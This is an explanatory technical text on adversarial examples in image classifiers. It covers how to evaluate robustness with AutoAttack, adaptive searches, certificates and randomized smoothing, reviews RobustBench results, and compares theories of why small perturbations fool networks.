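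Gradients can also vanish by accident. Multiplying the toy classifier's score by 100 changes none of its answers, but it brings the probability of class A for the grey picture very close to 1. The arithmetic that neural networks normally use then rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss to exactly 0. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 classifier whose accuracy was 89.48% under a search using the usual loss and 0% when they changed only the loss.

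Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search may have failed because of poor gradients.

- A single step along the gradient succeeds more often than many small steps.
- A search that only submits pictures and observes scores succeeds more often than one that uses gradients.
- The success rate does not reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. With no limit, the search could replace the picture with one from another class, so every search should succeed.
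- Random sampling within the budget finds perturbations that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The rounded toy classifier shows several of these signs. For example, its gradient reveals nothing about the weights, but queries that change one pixel at a time by 0.1 would still reveal all of them.

None of the signs is conclusive, and their absence doesn't prove that a network is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, a defence that adds noise to a network's weights and had passed all five checklist tests in the paper that introduced it. Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and tested them at a budget of 4 grey levels. After ten steps of projected gradient descent, accuracy was 50.94% without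 the noise and 60.60% with it, so the defence appeared to help. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, which meant the noise had made the network slightly worse. They recommend adding this averaging to the checklist, but warn that it may still miss some cases.

### AutoAttack and searches adapted to a defence

AutoAttack reduces the number of settings that a tester can get wrong. It runs four searches in a fixed order and applies each one only to the pictures for which the earlier searches found no adversarial change.

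1. A version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size, using the usual loss. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and goes back to the best point found so far.
2. The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
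3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, also for nine target classes. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current picture.
4. Square Attack, a random search that needs only scores. It gets 5,000 queries.

The loss in the second search is designed to withstand rescaling of the scores. For an untargeted search, it is

−(S_y − max_{k≠y} S_k) / (S_(1) − S_(3))

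where y is the correct class and S_(1) and S_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The targeted version changes the formula slightly but keeps this property.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic classifiers from published defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. The results for five of the classifiers show why it helps to use four different searches. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the budget is 0.3 for MNIST and about 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10.

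| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | Reported robust accuracy | Usual loss | New loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Modified training loss, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
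| Gradient regularization, CIFAR-10 | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The last classifier keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradients are of little use. The random search lowered accuracy much more than the gradient searches did, which is one of the warning signs. When Croce and colleagues ran it 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell further, to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if the random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient searches finish.

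The RobustBench leaderboard tests classifiers with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any search has found. It excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation loop on each picture, because no standard search is reliable for them. A tester shouldn't treat an AutoAttack figure for any of these classifiers as a reliable estimate.

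The alternative is to design a search for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this for 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Almost all of the original papers had included an adapted search, but many had reused one built to defeat an earlier defence. The team substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 with well-known techniques. Their searches were simpler than the original ones and usually stayed close to ordinary gradient steps with a well-chosen loss. Some of the original searches had used a loss that could reach its maximum without changing the classification, so even a perfect search would have failed.

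No single search would have worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adapting a search to a defence cannot be automated. Their experience suggests what to look for in a test report: which parts of the classifier could make gradients misleading, what the testers did about each, and which searches they tried without success.

Some testers also look at how a search proceeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step searches on 3,000 pictures of clothing for each of three small networks. One network was trained normally and the other two adversarially, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Under a search at 0.1, the loss rose almost equally for the two adversarially trained networks, to averages of 0.388 and 0.440. But at a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, respectively. Durgule concludes that a smooth, low loss curve does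 not measure robustness, and that the step at which each picture first fails is more informative.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the loss curves and the accuracies come from different budgets. At 0.1, the two networks' robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar loss curves are to be expected. The measurements of gradient direction are more informative. At the first step, successive gradients were well aligned for the network trained at 0.1 (an average cosine of 0.758) and poorly aligned for the one trained at 0.2 (0.198), although the latter was at least as robust. The steadiness of the gradients alone is therefore not evidence of whether a classifier is robust or fragile. Passing a test at one budget is also little evidence of robustness at a larger one, since doubling the budget reduced one network's robust accuracy from 73% to 8%.

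### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the classification of a particular picture. Robust accuracy is at least the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. The toy classifier's grey test picture already has one for changes of up to 19 grey levels per pixel.

Formal verification is used to try to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change a neural network's classification of an image. A common method lets every pixel take any value within the budget and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could have. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the classification cannot change.

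These bounds are safe but can be very loose, because they ignore how units rise and fall together. Suppose two units, u and v, both copy the same pixel, which can range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the score is 0.1 + u − v. The true score is always 0.1. The method allows u to be 0.4 while v is 0.6, so it puts the lowest possible score at −0.1 and the proof fails. Exact methods avoid this problem but do not scale to large networks. Croce and colleagues note that certified figures often fall far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind.

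The proven lower bound on a network's robust accuracy can come close to the upper bound found by attacking it. Croce and Hein report an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a perturbation budget of 0.3, and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. The true figure must lie between the two, a range of 0.64 points. A CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven 32.24% at 8 grey levels and 32.64% under AutoAttack, but it is a poor classifier, with only 44.73% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

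Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size, by changing the classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies of the picture, and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier gives the most common class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

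R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the radius formula and showed that these two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. If there are only two classes, or if the tester assumes the runner-up class has all the remaining probability, the formula becomes R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

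The toy classifier can be used to check this, since its grey test picture lies a known distance of 2.14 from the boundary. With σ = 1, the noise changes the score with a standard deviation of 1.4, so about 98.4% of noisy copies keep a positive score. Φ⁻¹(0.984) is 2.14, so R = 2.14, which matches the distance to the boundary.

The tester has to estimate p_A by sampling, which *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the main challenge in computing the radius. Suppose 984 of 1,000 noisy copies get the answer A. To be 99.9% sure of the certificate, the tester must use a cautious lower limit for p_A, about 0.968, which shrinks the radius to 1.85. Even if all 1,000 copies got the answer A, the limit would be 0.993 and the radius 2.46. A radius above 2.46 at this noise level would require more samples, so a reported radius depends partly on how much computing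 the tester did.

A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. To get the guarantee, an owner must classify many noisy copies of each picture during use, and the base network must classify noisy pictures accurately. The guarantee is also much weaker when converted to a limit per pixel. A colour picture 224 pixels wide has 150,528 values, and changing each by only 0.66 of a grey level gives a Euclidean length of 1. A certificate with a radius of 1 therefore does not rule out adversarial changes within the usual budgets of 4 or 8 grey levels.

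### Adversarial training and where results stand

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ_i max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(x_i + δ, y_i, θ)

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The inner part looks for the perturbation of each picture that most increases the network's loss, and the outer part looks for the weights that minimise this loss. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent before each update of the weights. With seven search steps, each update takes eight backward passes instead of one. If the inner search is weak, the resulting network may not resist perturbations found by a stronger search. Tramèr and colleagues found that several published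 defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone.

For the toy classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. If no pixel reaches black or white, the worst perturbation lowers every class A score by ε Σ|w_i| and raises every class B score by the same amount, which adds 2ε Σ|w_i| to the loss. The best weights are therefore the old ones moved 2ε closer to zero, with any weight smaller than 2ε in size becoming zero. All the toy's weights have a size of 0.05, so training at a budget of 0.025 or more sets them all to zero. If some pixels differed by 0.4 between the classes instead, training at a budget of 0.1 would leave those pixels with weights of 0.2 and drop the faint ones. Losing the class information in the faint pixels is one reason adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

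*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of the RobustBench entries, lists 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 grey levels. This is the AutoAttack figure for a network with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The lowest accuracy anyone has found for this network with any search is 73.10%, which puts it second on the leaderboard, behind a network with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

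The runner-up is the leader with an extra operation, MeanSparse, added after training. Under AutoAttack, the addition seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.57 percentage points, but a search that replaced MeanSparse's gradient with a smooth approximation showed a loss of 0.61 points. The leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, contain three more cases like this.

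| Base network and addition | Base network, lowest known | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader, MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Another CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100 leader, MeanSparse | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Another CIFAR-10 network, differential-equation block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

In all four cases, the addition appeared to help under AutoAttack but to do harm under a more suitable search. For the last network, that search included computing perturbations on the base network and transferring them. An improvement of a point or two under a standard search is therefore weak evidence that a change helps when it could also have made the gradients less useful.

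Over the longer term, robust accuracy has clearly improved. The best CIFAR-10 figure rose from 44.04% for a 2018 network to 73.71% for a 2024 one. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% after AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 leader has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% accuracy on unaltered pictures. For ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4 grey levels, the best AutoAttack figure Bunzel lists is 62.12%, with 78.80% on unaltered pictures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points after training a very large network on a far bigger collection of pictures. The newest networks in Bunzel's review date from 2024, so current methods may do better.

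Bunzel is mainly interested in how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose. He compared 186 robust networks with the best ordinary classifier for each dataset and, where he could, with an ordinary network of the same design. The table gives averages, with the gaps in percentage points. The last column uses only the networks for which he found an exact match.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Gap to best ordinary classifier | Gap to same design |
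|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels per pixel | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 grey levels per pixel | 66.61% | −29.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels per pixel | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary classifiers also have newer designs and often more training data. The estimate may still be too low for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because many of the strongest robust networks trained on millions of extra synthetic pictures that the matching ordinary networks lacked. An owner choosing a component may care more about the gap between the robust networks and the best ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier gets 0.5% of pictures wrong, compared with more than 6% for the most robust networks.

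### What a pass leaves untested

A pass applies only to the norm and perturbation budget tested. Athalye and colleagues note that training on per-pixel perturbations gives only limited protection under other norms. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in use.

A deeper problem is that the test penalises only changes of answer. It assumes that every perturbation within the budget leaves the correct label unchanged, which is not always true. On MNIST, a Euclidean budget of 4 is enough to turn 16 black pixels white, and a stroke of that size can make a 1 look like a 7. A classifier that still answers "1" passes the test and is wrong. A certificate for this budget would prove that the classifier must make this mistake. Researchers call this fault excessive invariance, meaning that the classifier ignores changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann,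 Carlini, Papernot and Jacobsen criticised the usual definition of robustness in 2020. To find such faults, a tester has to make changes that alter what people see and check whether the classifier's answer changes to match.

Robust classifiers can also disagree with people about pictures that are not close to any test picture. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such disagreements in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% at 4 grey levels. For each pair of classifiers, they chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched for a picture that one classifier would confidently put in the first class and the other in the second. An image generator produced the pictures, so they contained object-like shapes instead of noise. The search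 adjusted the generator's inputs using only the classifiers' output probabilities, so uninformative gradients could not affect it.

This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and ten of them judged each image by choosing between the two classes. On images designed to make it disagree with another model, each classifier predicted individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the same as chance. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same image predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

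This result is partly due to how Reznik and colleagues selected the images. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. Each classifier appears in the same number of pairs, so the average agreement over all four must be 50%, however good or bad they are. The experiment could still have shown one classifier doing better than the rest, but none did. When Reznik and colleagues simulated a classifier with the same category boundaries as people, it agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that none of the four has human-like boundaries, but the 50% figure doesn't estimate how often they would agree with people on ordinary photographs.

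Comparing a classifier with people is fairer on images it had no part in producing. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on images made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They also tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were not made to target these 17 classifiers, so targeting does not explain the 14-point gap. The images are still unusual, though, because they had divided two strong models.

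None of this contradicts the classifiers' robust accuracies, because the images differ from real photographs by more than the small perturbations that adversarial training covers. Among the 17 further classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, but a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

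## What the perturbations that succeed reveal about the classifier

Researchers have offered several explanations for why a classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can misclassify slightly altered versions of them. More than one can be true of the same network, but the differences between them matter to a tester because they imply different remedies.

### Many tiny effects that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks are fragile because they are too close to linear. If a weighted sum has n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, changing every input by ε in the right direction changes the sum by εmn. With the same limit on each pixel, the combined effect therefore grows with the number of pixels. Designers choose nearly linear units because networks built from them are easier to train.

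The toy classifier shows how this scales. If all n weights have the same size, their absolute values add up to √n · ‖w‖₂, so a score of s reaches zero at

ε = s / (√n · ‖w‖₂)

For the grey test picture this is 3/(28 × 1.4) = 0.0765, or 19.5 grey levels, as before. If the picture instead has 150,528 values, with the score still at +3 and the Euclidean length of the weights still 1.4, the threshold falls to about 0.0055 per value, or 1.4 grey levels. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is 2.14 in both cases, but in the larger picture it is spread over more values.

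The same arithmetic explains why random noise does little harm. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the toy's score typically changes by 1.4ε instead of 39.2ε. Training on such noise gives almost no protection against the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of digits perturbed by that method, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training.

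A single step along the gradient flips many networks' answers, as we would expect if the networks were nearly linear. But many small steps succeed far more often, so the networks cannot be close to linear across the whole range of allowed perturbations.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the scaling argument itself because the score usually grows in a larger picture too. If every pixel of the toy's picture became 192 identical pixels, each with the old weight of ±0.05, and b grew by the same factor, the score would rise from 3 to 576, but the threshold would still be 19.5 grey levels.

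They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, enlarged from 28 to 200 pixels a side. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. These lengths correspond to about 42 and 40 grey levels per pixel, so having 51 times as many pixels hardly changed the perturbation needed per pixel. The linear explanation therefore depends on the extra assumption that the score does not grow in step with the image size.

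Linearity alone does not make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. The shortest path across its decision boundary changed the right half from black through grey to white, so people would also see the class change.

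Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary lies close to the data when it tilts along a direction in which the pictures hardly vary. Suppose the toy's pictures had 100 extra pixels around the edge that are black in every picture. Giving each of these pixels a weight of −5 would leave every picture's score, and so the accuracy, unchanged, but brightening them by two grey levels would now turn the grey picture into a B. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes deliberately tilting a linear classifier of 3s and 7s in this way. The more the classifier tilted, the smaller the perturbation needed to flip an answer. Tanay and Griffin found that suitable regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, prevents the strongest perturbations of this kind in linear classifiers.

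### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They call any number f(x) computed from a picture a feature. With y = +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary perturbs each picture to make y · f(x) as low as possible:

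useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful: E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Each pixel of the toy classifier is useful but not robust. Its feature f(x) is its brightness minus the midpoint between the two class averages, with the sign reversed for pixels that are darker in class A. The average of y · f(x) is 0.025, and an adversary can lower it by ε. When ε is 8 grey levels, or 0.031, the pixel points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training still uses the pixel, because training rewards any feature that predicts the label.

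To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures with labels that look wrong.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on normal pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to one particular other class.
3. They searched for a small perturbation that made the classifier give the target class.
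4. They labelled the perturbed picture with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested it on normal, unperturbed test pictures with their correct labels.

A person would learn nothing useful from this set with the random labels, and would learn the wrong names with the fixed rule. The new classifier did much better.

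| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule figure is lower than the random-target figure but more convincing. With random targets, the perturbations might add faint traces of the target class that people could, in principle, use too. Under the fixed rule, everything visible in a dog picture consistently predicts the wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible features would do worse than guessing. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something in the perturbations that also occurs in normal pictures of the target class.

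The comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* objects that the new classifier may be copying the old one, whose answers supplied the labels. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the new network has a different design, so it cannot be copying weights. It could copy only the features that the old network uses, and the copy would be accurate on real pictures only if those features were useful there.

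They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that contains mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until that network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with some robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10. The resulting network classified 84.5% of unaltered pictures correctly and kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3 grey levels, where an ordinary network kept 3.7%. At 8 levels it had 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used to make the training pictures. The accuracies on perturbed pictures come from targeted searches, and untargeted ones would give lower figures. Choosing the training pictures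 therefore recovers only part of the robustness that adversarial training gives. Crawford and colleagues found that the new network again used fragile features.

If different networks learn the same fragile features, perturbations should transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures made with one network. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's perturbations.

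In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) reached a similar conclusion by studying the shape of the decision boundary. For each class, they used DeepFool to move many pictures to the boundary, measured how sharply the boundary curved in every direction there, and averaged the results. Moving a picture along the most curved directions pushed it into or out of the class, largely regardless of what the picture showed. The great majority of directions were flat, and moving a picture along them had almost no effect.

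They then kept only the test pictures' components along selected directions. A fairly small number of curved directions often preserved most of the accuracy, and the perturbations from three search methods lay mainly along the same directions. In the toy classifier this is true by construction, because only movement along w changes the score, so accuracy and vulnerability to perturbations both depend entirely on w.

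A defence that suppresses the fragile directions should therefore reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues checked this by shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 pixels a side to 100 and enlarging them again before classification. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. DeepFool perturbations computed without this step changed only 41.65% of answers instead of all of them. Most of this apparent gain in robustness disappeared when the perturbations were made ten times larger, which was still less than 2% of the picture's Euclidean length. They then changed 88.30% of answers.

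The tilted linear classifier shows that the directions in which small perturbations change a classifier's output don't have to contribute to its accuracy. Jetley and colleagues showed, however, that these directions mostly do contribute to accuracy in the networks they tested.

### Perturbations that are plain errors

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every perturbation works through useful features, and some do not. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes a search for perturbations that fool one network and no other. He trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starts. The search then minimised

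L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x + δ, y)

The first term pushes the network under attack, f, towards the target class t. The second keeps the ten other networks, f_i, on the correct class y. With a budget of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, the resulting perturbations fooled f 98.6% of the time but carried over to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations from ordinary projected gradient descent fooled f 99.6% of the time and carried over 52.1% of the time.

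Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment under the fixed rule. A classifier trained on his special perturbations scored 2.5% on normal test pictures. It scored 75.9% when he counted the shifted labels as correct, so it had learned to recognise what the pictures visibly showed but gave it the wrong label. The perturbations exploited errors in one set of weights and contained nothing that the new classifier could use to recognise the target class.

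The results of this experiment vary even with ordinary perturbations. Nakkiran measured 23.7% accuracy on normal pictures with a budget of 8 grey levels, and 33.2% with a Euclidean budget of 2.5, five times the budget Ilyas and colleagues used. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4%, and 62.0% with random targets. All four figures are well above the 10% expected by chance, so the effect is real, but its size depends on the network and on the search.

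In Nakkiran's other example, fragility comes from wrong labels. The pictures were all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% were mislabeled. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

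Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of perturbation are in ordinary searches. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from new random starts and averaged the copies' outputs. They then divided the difference between the average outputs for the original and perturbed pictures by the typical difference between normal pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the copies' outputs also change class, while a result near 0 means that only the attacked network's output does. The table gives the share of successful perturbations of CIFAR-10 pictures that were plain errors, defined as results below 0.10.

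| Budget in grey levels | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32 | not reported | 3.5% |

The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds. Even so, the smallest perturbations that work are often plain errors, while larger budgets let the search change features that other copies also use. At the usual budget of 8 levels, nearly all successes against an ordinary network change these shared features, but more than a third of those against the adversarially trained one are errors.

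The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly, cut the share of plain errors at a budget of 1 grey level from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it left the average change per pixel needed to alter shared features at about 0.013, compared with 0.051 for the adversarially trained network.

### Classes that take up too much of input space

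In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric cause in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each class, they consider the set of all inputs to which a network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. If each class's set spreads through almost the whole input space, every picture will be close to a member of every set.

To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability upwards, keeping pixels between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times per class and estimate the dimension of the collected samples in two ways.

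The participation ratio uses the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal directions:

d = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the rest, d is 2. If they vary equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension from the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this ratio is above μ with probability μ^(−d), so the median is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. Without an enormous number of samples, the method underestimates high dimensions, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds.

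The classes of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060 and a neighbour estimate of at least 500, compared with about 10 and 20 for the photographs in each class. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's classes had a participation ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave similar results, and a class defined by a meaningless string of letters had as high a dimension as one defined by "a photo of a bedroom".

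The search starts from noise that already varies equally in every direction. A million noise pictures would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 without any classifier, so the figure of 3,060 shows that the samples kept nearly all the variety they started with. This is still informative, because Salvatore and colleagues also found that the search barely had to move such pictures, but it means that the dimension and the distance moved partly measure the same thing.

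Strictly speaking, the set has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, because a probability above 0.9 stays above 0.9 after a small enough change in any direction. The estimates describe how evenly the samples spread. The figures of 10 and 20 describe a collection of photographs, which is much smaller than the set of everything people would recognise as a dog.

Salvatore and colleagues tested their idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension fell, reaching a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to the class rose from near zero to about 600; the average squared distance between two random pictures is 512. For a few classes of the most robust networks, with participation ratios of 80 to 140, the samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. ImageNet networks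 from RobustBench followed the same pattern.

The correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility. No experiment changed the dimension alone, and most of the robust networks had adversarial training, which could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy separately. The cut-off of 0.9 is also stricter for robust networks. Their average probability on correctly classified test pictures is 60% to 70%, while for ordinary networks it is often 95% or more, so the search has to change a picture much more to reach 0.9. Setting each network's cut-off so that the same share of test pictures passes would make it equally strict for all of them. A better test of whether high dimension causes fragility would be to train networks to have low-dimensional classes without showing them any perturbed pictures, and then measure their robust accuracy.

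### The effect of picture size

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues varied the number of input dimensions by reducing the same photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and training a separate network for each size. They did this with three datasets, four network designs and four types of training or defence, for a total of 192 networks. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per input value that was enough to change the classification of 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

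This change generally fell as the pictures got larger. The table converts the results for the most robust network at each size into a typical change per value and a total Euclidean length.

| Dataset | Grey levels, 64 pixels | Grey levels, 400 pixels | Length, 64 pixels | Length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food, 30 classes | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
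| AI-generated pictures, by generator | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

This bears on the dispute about the linear explanation. The change needed per value would fall by a factor of 6.25 between the two sizes if the Euclidean distance to the boundary stayed fixed, and would not fall at all if Tanay and Griffin's scaling held exactly. It actually fell by factors of about 2.4 to 4.8. Larger pictures are easier to attack when the limit is per pixel, but they need a larger total change, so whether they are more fragile depends on the norm.

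Averaged over target classes, making the classifier choose a specific wrong class took a change only about 1.5 to 2 times as large, in Euclidean distance, as making it choose any wrong class. This fits the idea that every class is close to every picture.

Several theorems state that adversarial perturbations are unavoidable in high dimensions. They rely on the fact that if a set fills less than half of a high-dimensional cube, almost all its points lie close to the set's boundary. They also assume that each class of real pictures spreads fairly evenly through the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny volume, which shrinks rapidly as the pictures get larger. With the volumes they measured, one well-known theorem's lower bound on the probability of a successful perturbation is negative, so it guarantees nothing. They leave open whether the effect of picture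 size comes from geometry, the data or the design of neural networks.

### Features that interfere with each other

Another explanation, which researchers had proposed by 2022, concerns how a network stores features. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the network needs to represent several thousand features, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly raises or lowers the readings of unrelated features.

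Small overlaps can add up as small weights do. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average overlap of about 0.035. Suppose a perturbation activates 1,000 features at 5% of their normal strength, and each is selected, or has its sign reversed, so that it raises the reading of an unrelated feature. That reading rises by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.035, or about 1.8 times the unrelated feature's normal strength, though nothing in the picture corresponds to that feature.

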